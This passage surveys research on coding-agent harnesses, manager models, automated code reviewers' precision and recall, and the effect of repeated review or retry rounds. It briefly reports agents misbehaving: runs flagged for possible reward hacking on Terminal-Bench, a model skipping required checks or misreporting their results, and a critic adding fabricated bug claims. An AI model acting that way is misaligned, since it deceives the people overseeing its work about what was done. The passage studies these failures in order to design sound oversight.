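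Wang and colleagues also tested single management decisions. At each of 160 points in recorded runs, they wrote three alternatives to the manager's instruction and carried out all four to see which led to the best result. Of the models tested, GPT-5.5 chose the best instruction most often, in 61.9% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. This supports the premise that models often make poor control decisions, but some of the choices counted as wrong may also have led to success with more work.

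The cost of a manager model's own calls is a poor guide to the total cost of a run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own calls cost $0.15 per run, but the work it delegated brought the total to $32.66 per run, and it succeeded in 68 of 240 runs. The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had 81 successes at $11.58 per run, and Claude Opus 4.8 also had 81, at $20.63 per run.

GLM 5.2, which did worse than no manager, often failed to give any instruction. On the full tasks, 271 of its 1,849 responses reached the output limit, usually while it was still reasoning, and the benchmark counted these as failures. In ordinary use, a few lines of code could prevent some of these failures by catching an empty response and asking again or restating the goal.

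### A state machine on Terminal-Bench

StateM gives the worker more freedom than the COBOL program did, because it controls only the moves between phases. Qin and colleagues tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each. They developed the runbook with GPT-5.5 and used it unchanged with other models.

| Model | Reference score | With StateM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 92.1% |
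| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, same runbook | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, adapted runbook | 82.7% | 88.1% |

One of the largest gains was on a task to set up a web server that updates when a user pushes code through Git. GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts without StateM and succeeded in all five with it. The runbook required the worker to copy the repository, push a change and fetch the page, as a user would. If the test altered the server, the worker had to restore it before moving on. A check like this might have prevented the failures in Zhang and colleagues' Git task, where workers broke their own servers by testing them.

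These gains are probably larger than a new user would see. Qin and colleagues took the reference scores from public results instead of rerunning the agents without StateM. They also measured the state machine together with the runbook's advice, which they developed by studying failures on the same benchmark. Some of that advice may just reflect how the benchmark grades, since the grader for the DNA insertion tasks expects the leftmost valid position, which the task descriptions don't mention. Reviewers also flagged nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs for possible reward hacking, and counting all nine as failures would lower its score to 93.3%.

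A second test, on office and web tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, better shows how well the method works on new examples. Qin and colleagues wrote a runbook for each type of task using one set of examples, then tested it on others. The score rose from 86.1% to 91.7% on the examples used for development, but only from 84.4% to 85.8% on the new ones.

The effect also depended on the type of task. With both sets combined, scores rose by 12.2 points on budget approvals but fell by 2.8 on code refactoring and by 3.7 on managing a shop's stock. The stock runbook had plenty of procedure but lacked important rules, such as those for sending emails, which can't be undone. Qin and colleagues concluded that they had put the controls in the wrong places. After they replaced the general procedure with specific rules, the stock management score rose from 86.4% to 90.1% in a later rerun.

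The gain from StateM was 9.0 points with GPT-5.5 and 10.4 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not shrink with the newer model. But without StateM, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.5, which makes this a limited test of whether better models make a harness unnecessary. The unchanged runbook also gave DeepSeek no benefit, so a team that changes models should test its harness again.

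### Agents that check and merge at OpenAI

OpenAI has used both agent judgment and program rules on a full product. *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Ryan Lopopolo, February 2026) describes an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and the configuration of the automated checks. The codebase reached about a million lines in five months.

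The team grew from three engineers to seven, and Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. That is roughly 10 to 25 a day for the team, which would leave little time to read each one closely. Agents therefore handled the work from reproducing a bug to validating and merging the fix, while engineers set the direction. Lopopolo also describes strict architectural rules that the system enforced mechanically, so the team did not rely on the agents' judgment for the structure of the code.

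Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The project shows that such an arrangement can produce software people use. It doesn't show how much the agents' checks contributed, because nobody built the same product another way for comparison. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's site, argues that a harness should direct people's effort to where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

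### Which duties to put in code

The evidence favors using code for duties whose correct execution a program can define. These include running the required tests on the final version, starting the review, counting rounds, tracking spending, and recording how the run ended. They are easy to program, and AgentLens shows a model sometimes skipping required checks or misreporting their results. Code should also enforce approvals. If a person must approve a change to personal data, the worker should not have permission to make that change until the program has recorded the approval.

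The model should usually decide how to investigate a problem, how to repair it and what else to test. Success rates in the COBOL experiment were higher with model control, which suggests that this freedom is useful even on a task with fixed stages. StateM combines model control with program control by letting the worker choose its actions within a phase while a program checks whether it can leave that phase. StateM can also let the worker add checks during a run, so that it can make the review stricter when it discovers a new risk. The owner keeps the power to remove checks.

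It is less clear whether a program or a model should choose the next assignment. A program that restates the goal is a sensible starting point because it made the LoopArena worker more consistent and cost less than any of the managing models. A team with long, multistage projects could then try a managing model on a sample of its own tasks and keep it if the extra successes justify the cost.

For the CSV export, the program would run the full test suite, give the request and diff to a reviewer, and hold the pull request until a person approves the access to customer data. The worker would decide which files to read, where to put the permission check and how to test it. If the worker found that another page exposed the same list, it could add a test for that page, and the program would then require that test to pass.

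## How often reviewers are wrong

A program that runs a review loop has to act on whatever the reviewer reports, and precision and recall measure how far it can rely on those reports. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are right, so every false rejection lowers it. Recall is the share of faults that the reviewer finds, so every false acceptance lowers it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a reviewer can get perfect recall by objecting to everything, or perfect precision by objecting only to code that doesn't compile.

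### A thousand changes

Suppose a coding agent produces 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. The reviewer catches 80% of the faulty changes and objects to 10% of the sound ones.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound changes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80%, but precision is only 47% (80 of 170 objections are correct). The reviewer objects to only one sound change in ten, but there are nine times as many sound changes as faulty ones, so more than half of its objections are wrong. The review is still useful because it reduces the share of faulty changes from 10% to 2.4% (20 of the 830 that pass).

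The share of changes that are faulty before review is called the base rate, and precision depends heavily on it:

```
precision = (recall × base rate) /
            (recall × base rate + false rejection rate × (1 − base rate))
```

The same reviewer gives very different results with a better or worse worker:

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Objections | Precision | Faulty changes among those passed |
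|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 114 | 14% | 4 of 886 |
| 100 | 170 | 47% | 20 of 830 |
| 500 | 450 | 89% | 100 of 550 |

A reviewer therefore seems to get worse as the worker improves, even if the reviewer hasn't changed. For the same reason, a precision figure from one project may not hold for another.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first one's, would catch 16 of the 20 faulty changes that the first passed (80%). It would also object to 81 of the 810 sound changes that the first passed (10%). If the supervisor sends work back whenever either reviewer objects, it stops almost every fault but raises many more false alarms than it would with one reviewer. If it requires both to object, it raises far fewer false alarms but misses more faults.

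| Arrangement | Faulty changes stopped | Sound changes stopped | Precision | Faulty changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| Independent errors, either objection counts | 96 | 171 | 36% | 4 |
| Independent errors, both must object | 64 | 9 | 88% | 36 |
| Identical errors, either rule | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |

A second reviewer that makes the same errors as the first doubles the cost of review without changing the result. Real pairs fall somewhere between making identical errors and making independent ones. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the same errors, while independent reviewers with the same recall would have had about 24 in common.

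### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. It automatically reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside. The team deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. They want each finding to have a high value on this formula:

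```
P(correct) × cost saved
  − cost of human checking
  − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a correct finding saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A finding is then worth reporting if its chance of being right is above about 23%. At the 47% precision of the example, the average finding saves a net of almost 16 minutes. A correct comment about a typo might save two minutes but still takes 10 to check, for a net loss of eight. Trębacz and colleagues warn that correct comments on style can do more harm than good.

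False alarms matter less when a coding agent reads the findings, since its time is less valuable than a person's. But they can still do harm in an automated loop, because the agent may break correct code in response. Trębacz and colleagues also distinguish reviewing for people from checking during training, where they accept oversensitive checks to catch as many mistakes as possible.

Most earlier reviewers received only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised a large number of false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Training it specifically for review improved it further. People judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

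At OpenAI, authors change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex. The figure is 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex pull requests, so the lower figure might reflect shared blind spots, or people might treat comments on an agent's code differently. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both.

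### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a slower and more expensive product. Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, with more agents for larger changes. The system then checks the suspected bugs to remove false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve the pull request.

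Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the review system's findings as incorrect. After the company adopted the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. In one case, it flagged a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The change's author fixed the problem before the merge and said they would not have noticed it alone.

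### Why these figures are not precision

Neither OpenAI's 52.7% nor Anthropic's 99% is a measurement of precision. Developers may leave the code unchanged after a correct comment because the problem is minor or can wait, and they may follow a wrong comment because the suggested change looks harmless and Codex can make it in seconds. OpenAI's true precision could therefore be higher or lower than 52.7%.

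The Anthropic figure depends on how often engineers mark findings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 findings are wrong, but engineers mark only 8 of them as incorrect. The share marked incorrect is then 0.8%, although precision is 80%. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that pull requests now get more comments that someone considers substantive, which could happen at almost any level of precision.

These numbers don't measure missed faults. In the example of 1,000 changes, the 20 faulty ones that pass produce no comment for a developer to accept or reject. If the reviewer had caught only 8 of the 100 faulty changes instead of 80, and raised proportionally fewer false alarms, its precision and the share of comments that developers acted on could have stayed the same.

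Trębacz and colleagues tested recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found many of these even with little computation, and more of them in code written by people than in code written by Codex. But the test can't include a fault that nobody had found before, so it probably overstates recall. The researchers also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix. That result is more relevant to missed faults, but they don't say how large the drop was. They warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

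### Useful comments, missed bugs

Measuring recall properly requires changes with known faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 bugs in SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that introduced them. Reviewers received each pull request, and three model judges decided whether any comment identified the bug. The judges also counted a comment as useful if it identified the bug or made another valid suggestion.

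Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the bugs, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that looked only at the comments would have had little reason to suspect that the reviewer was missing more than nine in ten bugs.

The best systems in the study, which used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found about a third of the bugs. They found a larger share of the severe bugs, 48.8% with GPT-5-mini and 45.8% with GPT-5.2. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not control what gets merged.

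Current models can find more than a third of the bugs, however. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the known bugs in public projects. The bugs and scoring rules differ, but Opus 5 is also newer and could search the repository and run code. Pereira and colleagues built two setups. The simpler one made a single model call on the diff, and the other had the model criticize and revise its own review.

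The judges introduce errors too. On 60 comments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three developers 71.7% of the time. The developers also often disagreed with each other, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The three model judges ranked systems similarly but gave different absolute scores, so comparisons between reviewers are more reliable when the same judge scored both.

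### Using tests to score a review

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which turns human reviewers' comments into tests to avoid relying on a model's opinion. Each test fails on the original pull request and passes on the version revised by its author to address the comment. To score a review tool, the benchmark has a coding agent revise the pull request using only the tool's review, then runs the tests. A pass means that the review led the agent to fix what the human reviewer had complained about.

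The benchmark has 234 tests from 184 pull requests. Only 42 run the code and check its behavior. The other 192 inspect the source text, for example to see whether it contains a particular kind of field.

| Tool | Comments | Behavior tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 23.1% |
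| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 20.1% |

Together, the four tools passed 97 tests (41.5%). They would have passed about 69% if their failures had been independent, and 32.1% if they had all failed on the same tests. The actual result is much closer to 32.1%, so running all four tools adds less than their separate scores suggest.

Some of the shared failures may come from the tests. In one pull request, a human reviewer objected to a database field limited to 200 characters and asked for a `TextField`, which has no limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400. The test checked the code for `TextField`, so Claude Code's review failed. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues defend this result because only the human's suggestion fully solved the problem. Still, the benchmark here measures the quality of the proposed fix as well as whether the reviewer noticed the problem. On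 the tests that check behavior, Codex did as well as Claude Code with a quarter as many comments.

The human reviewers scored 100% because the benchmark kept only comments that had led the coding agent to pass the test, so their score also doesn't measure human recall. Their reviews may have missed many other faults. Two people examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% useful, including many that no test covered. The tools commented more than the human reviewers on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less on design, documentation and maintainability.

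### A larger list of known problems

If human reviewers leave out many valid issues, a benchmark built from their comments will count a tool's correct findings as false alarms. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this error by adding issues that models found. It began with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Six models then reviewed the same pull requests, and more than 80 engineers checked the results. This added 1,114 valid issues, for a total of 1,505.

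A finding counts as right if its lines overlap with those of a known issue and a model judges that both express the same concern. In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the code with and without tools for exploring the repository. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on the same benchmark, comparing Claude Code and Codex with their own reviewer.

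| Model | Reviewing tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None, diff and description only | 8.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 39.9% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.8% | 4.9% |
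| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 32.1% | 15.5% |

The program around the model had a large effect on both precision and recall. With Claude Opus 4.6, switching from Claude Code to OpenCodeReview reduced the number of comments from nearly 6,000 to 889, raised precision by 27 percentage points and lowered recall by 9. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 in OpenCodeReview raised precision but lowered recall, because the reviewer made about half as many comments. Several people who built OpenCodeReview also helped build AACR-Bench, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

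Even a list of 1,505 issues is far from complete. The six models together found 1,145 of them, but 1,027 of those were each found by only one model. This suggests that another model would find valid issues that are not on the list, and the benchmark would count them as false alarms.

### Seven percent or eighty-five percent

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, looked for bugs in whole repositories, a broader task than reviewing a change. A model then compared each finding with 2,457 known bugs that existed in 20 projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It counted a match if repairing one would also repair the other.

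GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort had the highest recall, 20.8%, at a cost of $1,185. Only 6.7% of its 8,285 findings matched a known bug, and no model's precision exceeded 8.1%. Models that reported more findings had higher recall but similar precision.

The researchers then gave 100 findings from each of nine models to a panel of other models, which had to demonstrate each bug with a realistic input. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no known bug. A person separately graded 180 of the findings and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could settle.

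The models' precision is therefore about 7% if a finding has to match something maintainers fixed, and about 85% if it only has to be true. The first figure is too low, since maintainers don't fix every bug within 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a reviewer that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix over five to ten years would score only 26% to 47% on this measure. But they estimate that maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the models' true findings unfixed for at least a decade. By OpenAI's formula, many of these might not be worth a developer's time.

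Compared with the bugs maintainers had fixed, the models reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, and fewer failures to handle kinds of input the code should support. A team evaluating a reviewer should therefore check the reviewer's findings against the kinds of bugs that have caused trouble in its own project. None of these benchmarks included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so teams using those models have even more reason to run their own tests.

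### Filtering with tests

A filter reviews the findings instead of the code and deletes those it classifies as wrong. It works like adding a second reviewer and keeping only the findings both agree on, so it can raise precision but not recall. A fair evaluation has to count both the correct findings and the false alarms it deletes.

The safest filters require evidence from running code. For the CSV export, the reviewer could submit a test that signs in as an ordinary user and checks that the export is refused. If the test fails on the current code, that supports the finding. Jin and Chen's filter uses the same idea, comparing the original program with the reviewer's fix to catch objections to correct code.

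*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares this approach with a model's judgment. The task was to filter 200 warnings from automated code checkers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. In a system called EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 builds a small test program for each warning but doesn't make the final decision. The model makes that decision in the other two systems, BugLens and Codex. The precision figures in the table follow from the counts.

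| Filter | False alarms removed | Confirmed bugs removed | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |

The three filters, EVIDENT, BugLens and Codex, had similar precision. BugLens would rank first on precision alone, but it discarded 35% of the real bugs, and Codex discarded 45%. EVIDENT discarded none, but the study included only 40 real bugs, too few to show that it never would.

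A filter that requires a failing test would also delete valid comments about problems that tests can't detect, such as badly organized code. Tests written by models can be wrong too, as some were in Guo and colleagues' study.

OpenCodeReview filters findings less strictly. After a reviewing agent has explored the repository and written its findings, the same model checks them in a separate step, using only the findings and the diff. It may delete a finding only if the diff contradicts it, so findings that depend on code elsewhere are kept. This should protect most correct findings, but it also lets through any false claim about the rest of the repository. Li and colleagues credit the filter for their tool's high precision, but their comparison with Claude Code can't isolate the filter's effect because the two tools also explore the code differently.

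### Filtering with votes

Another method is to have several agents vote on each finding. If three independent reviewers with the error rates from the earlier example vote by majority, they stop about 90 of the 100 faulty changes and 25 of the 900 sound ones. Precision rises to 78% and recall to about 90%. All of this gain depends on the reviewers making independent errors, because three reviewers with identical errors would do no better than one.

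*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example of shared errors. In a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 agents, including all ten dedicated reviewers, agreed that the library had a flaw that would let attackers decrypt messages. A separate agent with a fresh context then compiled the library and ran three test cases. Two wrong keys produced identical results, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them, and the flaw did not exist. The earlier agents had all made the same mistaken assumption about what happens after the library accepts a forged message.

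After this, Agarwal required a test wherever one was possible and had agents argue over findings in the earlier stages. One agent argues that a finding is real while two others try to disprove it. Those two see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning, so they can't be persuaded by it. Findings that survive go through a larger round of the same kind, then a practical test, and finally a review by a model from another company.

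Over 31 days and seven projects, this process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. The remaining findings included several that the projects' maintainers accepted and fixed. But a high rejection rate is good only if the rejected findings were wrong, and Agarwal did not measure recall. In one case, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw in an image library because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for a more practical attack, found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough. Agarwal ran the project alone and changed the process along the way, so the results can't show which step helped.

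### A critic for the reviewer

Qiu and Gill tried a smaller arrangement in *Adversarial Review*. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer examines it, and a critic examines the review:

1. The main agent produces a version of the code, which then stays fixed while the other two discuss it.
2. The reviewer writes a review.
3. The critic looks for false findings in the review and for bugs that it missed.
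4. If they disagree, the reviewer responds, and they continue for up to five rounds.
5. If they agree at once that there are no faults, the process ends. Otherwise the main agent revises the code using the final review, and the process starts again.

On 105 programming contest problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the version with a critic raised the pass rate from 77% to 87%. A single reviewer left it at 77%, and two independent reviewers gave 75%. A system called MARS, with three separate reviewers and a fourth agent to combine their reports, reached 82%. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the main agent revised its code only once with one or two reviewers but could keep revising with a critic until both agents were satisfied. Some of the gain may come from these extra revisions.

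Adding a critic did not automatically make the reviews more accurate. On SWE-PRBench, the first version scored below a single reviewer, partly because the critic gave in to confident replies that offered no evidence. The critic also failed to filter out doubtful concerns. In one case, it accepted two or three of them from the reviewer along with a real bug, then added a speculative bug of its own. The judge considered three of the five resulting comments fabricated.

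Qiu and Gill then gave the critic three possible answers. It could agree with a finding, disagree by citing code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the bug or drop the finding. With these rules, the reviewer and critic together scored higher than two independent reviewers (F1 of 0.533, compared with 0.503). But Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

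The main agent, reviewer and critic together solved 75.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.6% for the main agent alone, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. One task only required adding an option for writing table headers. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the request. The main agent then added code for reading tables and removed an existing setting, and its solution failed the tests. Without a reviewer, the same model had solved the task with a smaller change. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks whether each finding falls within the request, and using the reviewer and critic only when the main agent is uncertain or the change affects high-risk code.

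## What happens over repeated rounds

A loop with several rounds gives the worker more chances to repair failing work, but also more chances to break correct work. Two simple models help predict which effect will be larger. One describes a loop that keeps revising the same work, and the other describes a loop that starts over until a reviewer accepts the result.

### Revising the same work

Suppose each round fixes a share f of the failing work and breaks a share r of the passing work. If p is the share that passes before a round, the share that passes afterwards is:

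```
new p = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × f
```

The passing share stops changing when a round breaks as much as it fixes, so that p × r equals (1 − p) × f. This happens at:

```
p = f / (f + r)
```

If the work starts below this level, more rounds improve it. If it starts above, more rounds make it worse.

Xiang and colleagues ran one round of review, which gives estimates of f and r. The last two columns of the table are predictions from the model.

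| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Passed before review | After one round | After three rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
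| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 74.9% | 71.0% |

These predictions assume that f and r stay constant, which nobody tested. The failing programs left after one round are probably harder to fix, so f is likely to fall. Also, after GPT-5.5 revises Claude's program, the program reviewed in the next round is partly GPT-5.5's own. The predictions are also based on small counts. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's ten failing drafts. If it had fixed one, the prediction would be 45%, and if it had fixed five, it would be 80%.

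The model is more useful for working out how much passing work a round can break before it does more harm than good. Another round helps only if r, the share of passing work it breaks, is below f × (1 − p) / p, where f is the share of failing work it fixes and p is the share of all work that already passes. Suppose a round fixes half of the failing work. If 60% of the work already passes, the round helps as long as it breaks less than a third of that passing work. If 95% passes, it must break less than 2.6%, so a better worker needs a more careful reviewer.

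*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) uses the same formula and reports measured values of r up to about 94%. It also warns that a small error in estimating the rates can make a harmful round look helpful.

### Losing a correct version

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) measured this kind of damage by forcing a worker to revise its code three times, even if the code was already correct, and varying the evidence available to the worker. The table shows the share of runs whose current version was correct.

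| Evidence | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date traces | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Up-to-date pass or fail result | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated traces | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| None | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

With up-to-date traces, 85.3% of runs produced a correct version at some point, but only 69.3% ended with one. A harness that recognized and saved correct versions would have avoided losing them in the other 16% of runs. A loop that can stop may also avoid this loss, since the experiment's rules required the worker to keep changing the code.

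### Retrying until the reviewer accepts

Now suppose the worker starts over after each rejection until the reviewer accepts an attempt. The reviewer accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. The table compares a task on which 60% of attempts are correct with one on which 10% are.

| Per 100 attempts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 54 | 9 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 18 |
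| Share of accepted work that is right | 87% | 33% |
| Average number of attempts until one is accepted | 1.6 | 3.7 |

The reviewer is equally accurate on both tasks, but more of the attempts on the harder task are wrong. Retrying can't raise the 33%, because each new attempt has the same chance of being right and the same reviewer checks it. It only makes the reviewer more likely to accept an attempt eventually.

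Retrying therefore fails most on hard tasks, which are also the tasks that get the most retries. Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks, half of each kind:

| Attempt | Tasks accepted | Of these, right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 445 | 315 | 71% |
| Second | 216 | 135 | 63% |
| Third | 117 | 63 | 54% |
| Fourth | 70 | 32 | 46% |

Easier tasks leave the loop early, so later acceptances come increasingly from harder ones. An acceptance on the fourth attempt therefore deserves much less trust than one on the first, although the reviewer's verdict looks the same.

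This model comes from work on resampling, which means generating new solutions until one passes a check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests to accept solutions and a more thorough set to check which were correct. As in the example, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. For some weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

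They also gave each accepted solution a value of 1 if it was right and a penalty if it was wrong. When the penalty was four times the value of a right solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. This is because, with that penalty, accepted solutions must be right more than 80% of the time to be worth having. The easier task above meets this standard at 87%, but the harder one, at 33%, isn't worth attempting.

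The models were old, the problems were small, and the best retry limit varied. Errors rose more slowly with extra attempts for the Code Llama models, so more retries were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

### Later tests of retrying

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending with a right answer after at most N attempts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then:

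```
chance of success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

The first factor is the ceiling, which is 87% for the easier task and 33% for the harder one. The second is the chance that the reviewer accepts anything within N attempts. Retries help on the harder task, raising success from 9% with one attempt to 26% with five, but by the fifth attempt the reviewer has accepted a wrong answer in 53% of cases.

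Assuming all tasks are equally hard makes retrying look better than it is. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Iyengar also found that stronger models' wrong programs pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Weaker models' accepted work is still wrong more often, as noted earlier, because those models produce so many more wrong programs. But the higher pass rate means a team can't assume its reviewer's 20% false acceptance rate will hold after it switches to a better worker.

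A strict reviewer can also do harm when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent solved 32.5% of tasks with one attempt and no reviewer. When a model judge could discard the attempt, the agent solved only 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct work and there was nothing to replace it. The best policy used no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

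### More rounds or more critics

In the retry model, attempts are unrelated, and in the revision model, rates are constant. Real review loops don't fit either model exactly, so measured results matter more. Zhang and colleagues extended one of their critic designs on Terminal-Bench by either repeating the review or having several critics examine the same version.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
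|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Workers in this comparison solved 56.8% of the tasks before any review. The first round of review added 5.9 percentage points, the second added 2.9, and the next two together added only 0.5, or about three runs out of roughly 600. The gains shrank faster than the revision model predicts. If each round had kept adding half as much as the one before, four rounds would have reached almost 68%, rather than about 66%.

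Four critics whose findings went to the worker together did almost as well as four rounds of review, at a 19% lower total cost. The critics cost about $0.14 per run either way, so the saving came from the worker, which revised its work once instead of after every review. A single revision should also give the worker fewer chances to break something, although the study did not measure this separately.

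The averages hide differences between workers. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Kimi's drop amounts to about two runs, so it may be due to chance, but the figures give no reason to run a second round with that model.

### An audit that took 17 cycles

Some changes need far more than two rounds. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to 189 files in an application of more than 700,000 lines. The application is itself a coding agent, and the change was meant to let a request keep running after the user closes its panel. Several parts of the code relied on the panel staying open.

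The agent first wrote a specification and checked it against the existing code in 14 cycles, making about 85 corrections. It then wrote the new code and compared it with the frozen specification in 17 more cycles, each in a new session. Nobody read the code or ran the program until these cycles were over. The job took three days and cost $2,430.

The 17 cycles produced 116 corrections to the code:

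| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The number of problems found per cycle did not fall steadily. Cycle 15 found ten, and the next cycle found none. A limit of three cycles would have ended the audit after 31 corrections. A rule to stop when a cycle finds fewer than three problems would have ended it at cycle 5, with 62 corrections still to come.

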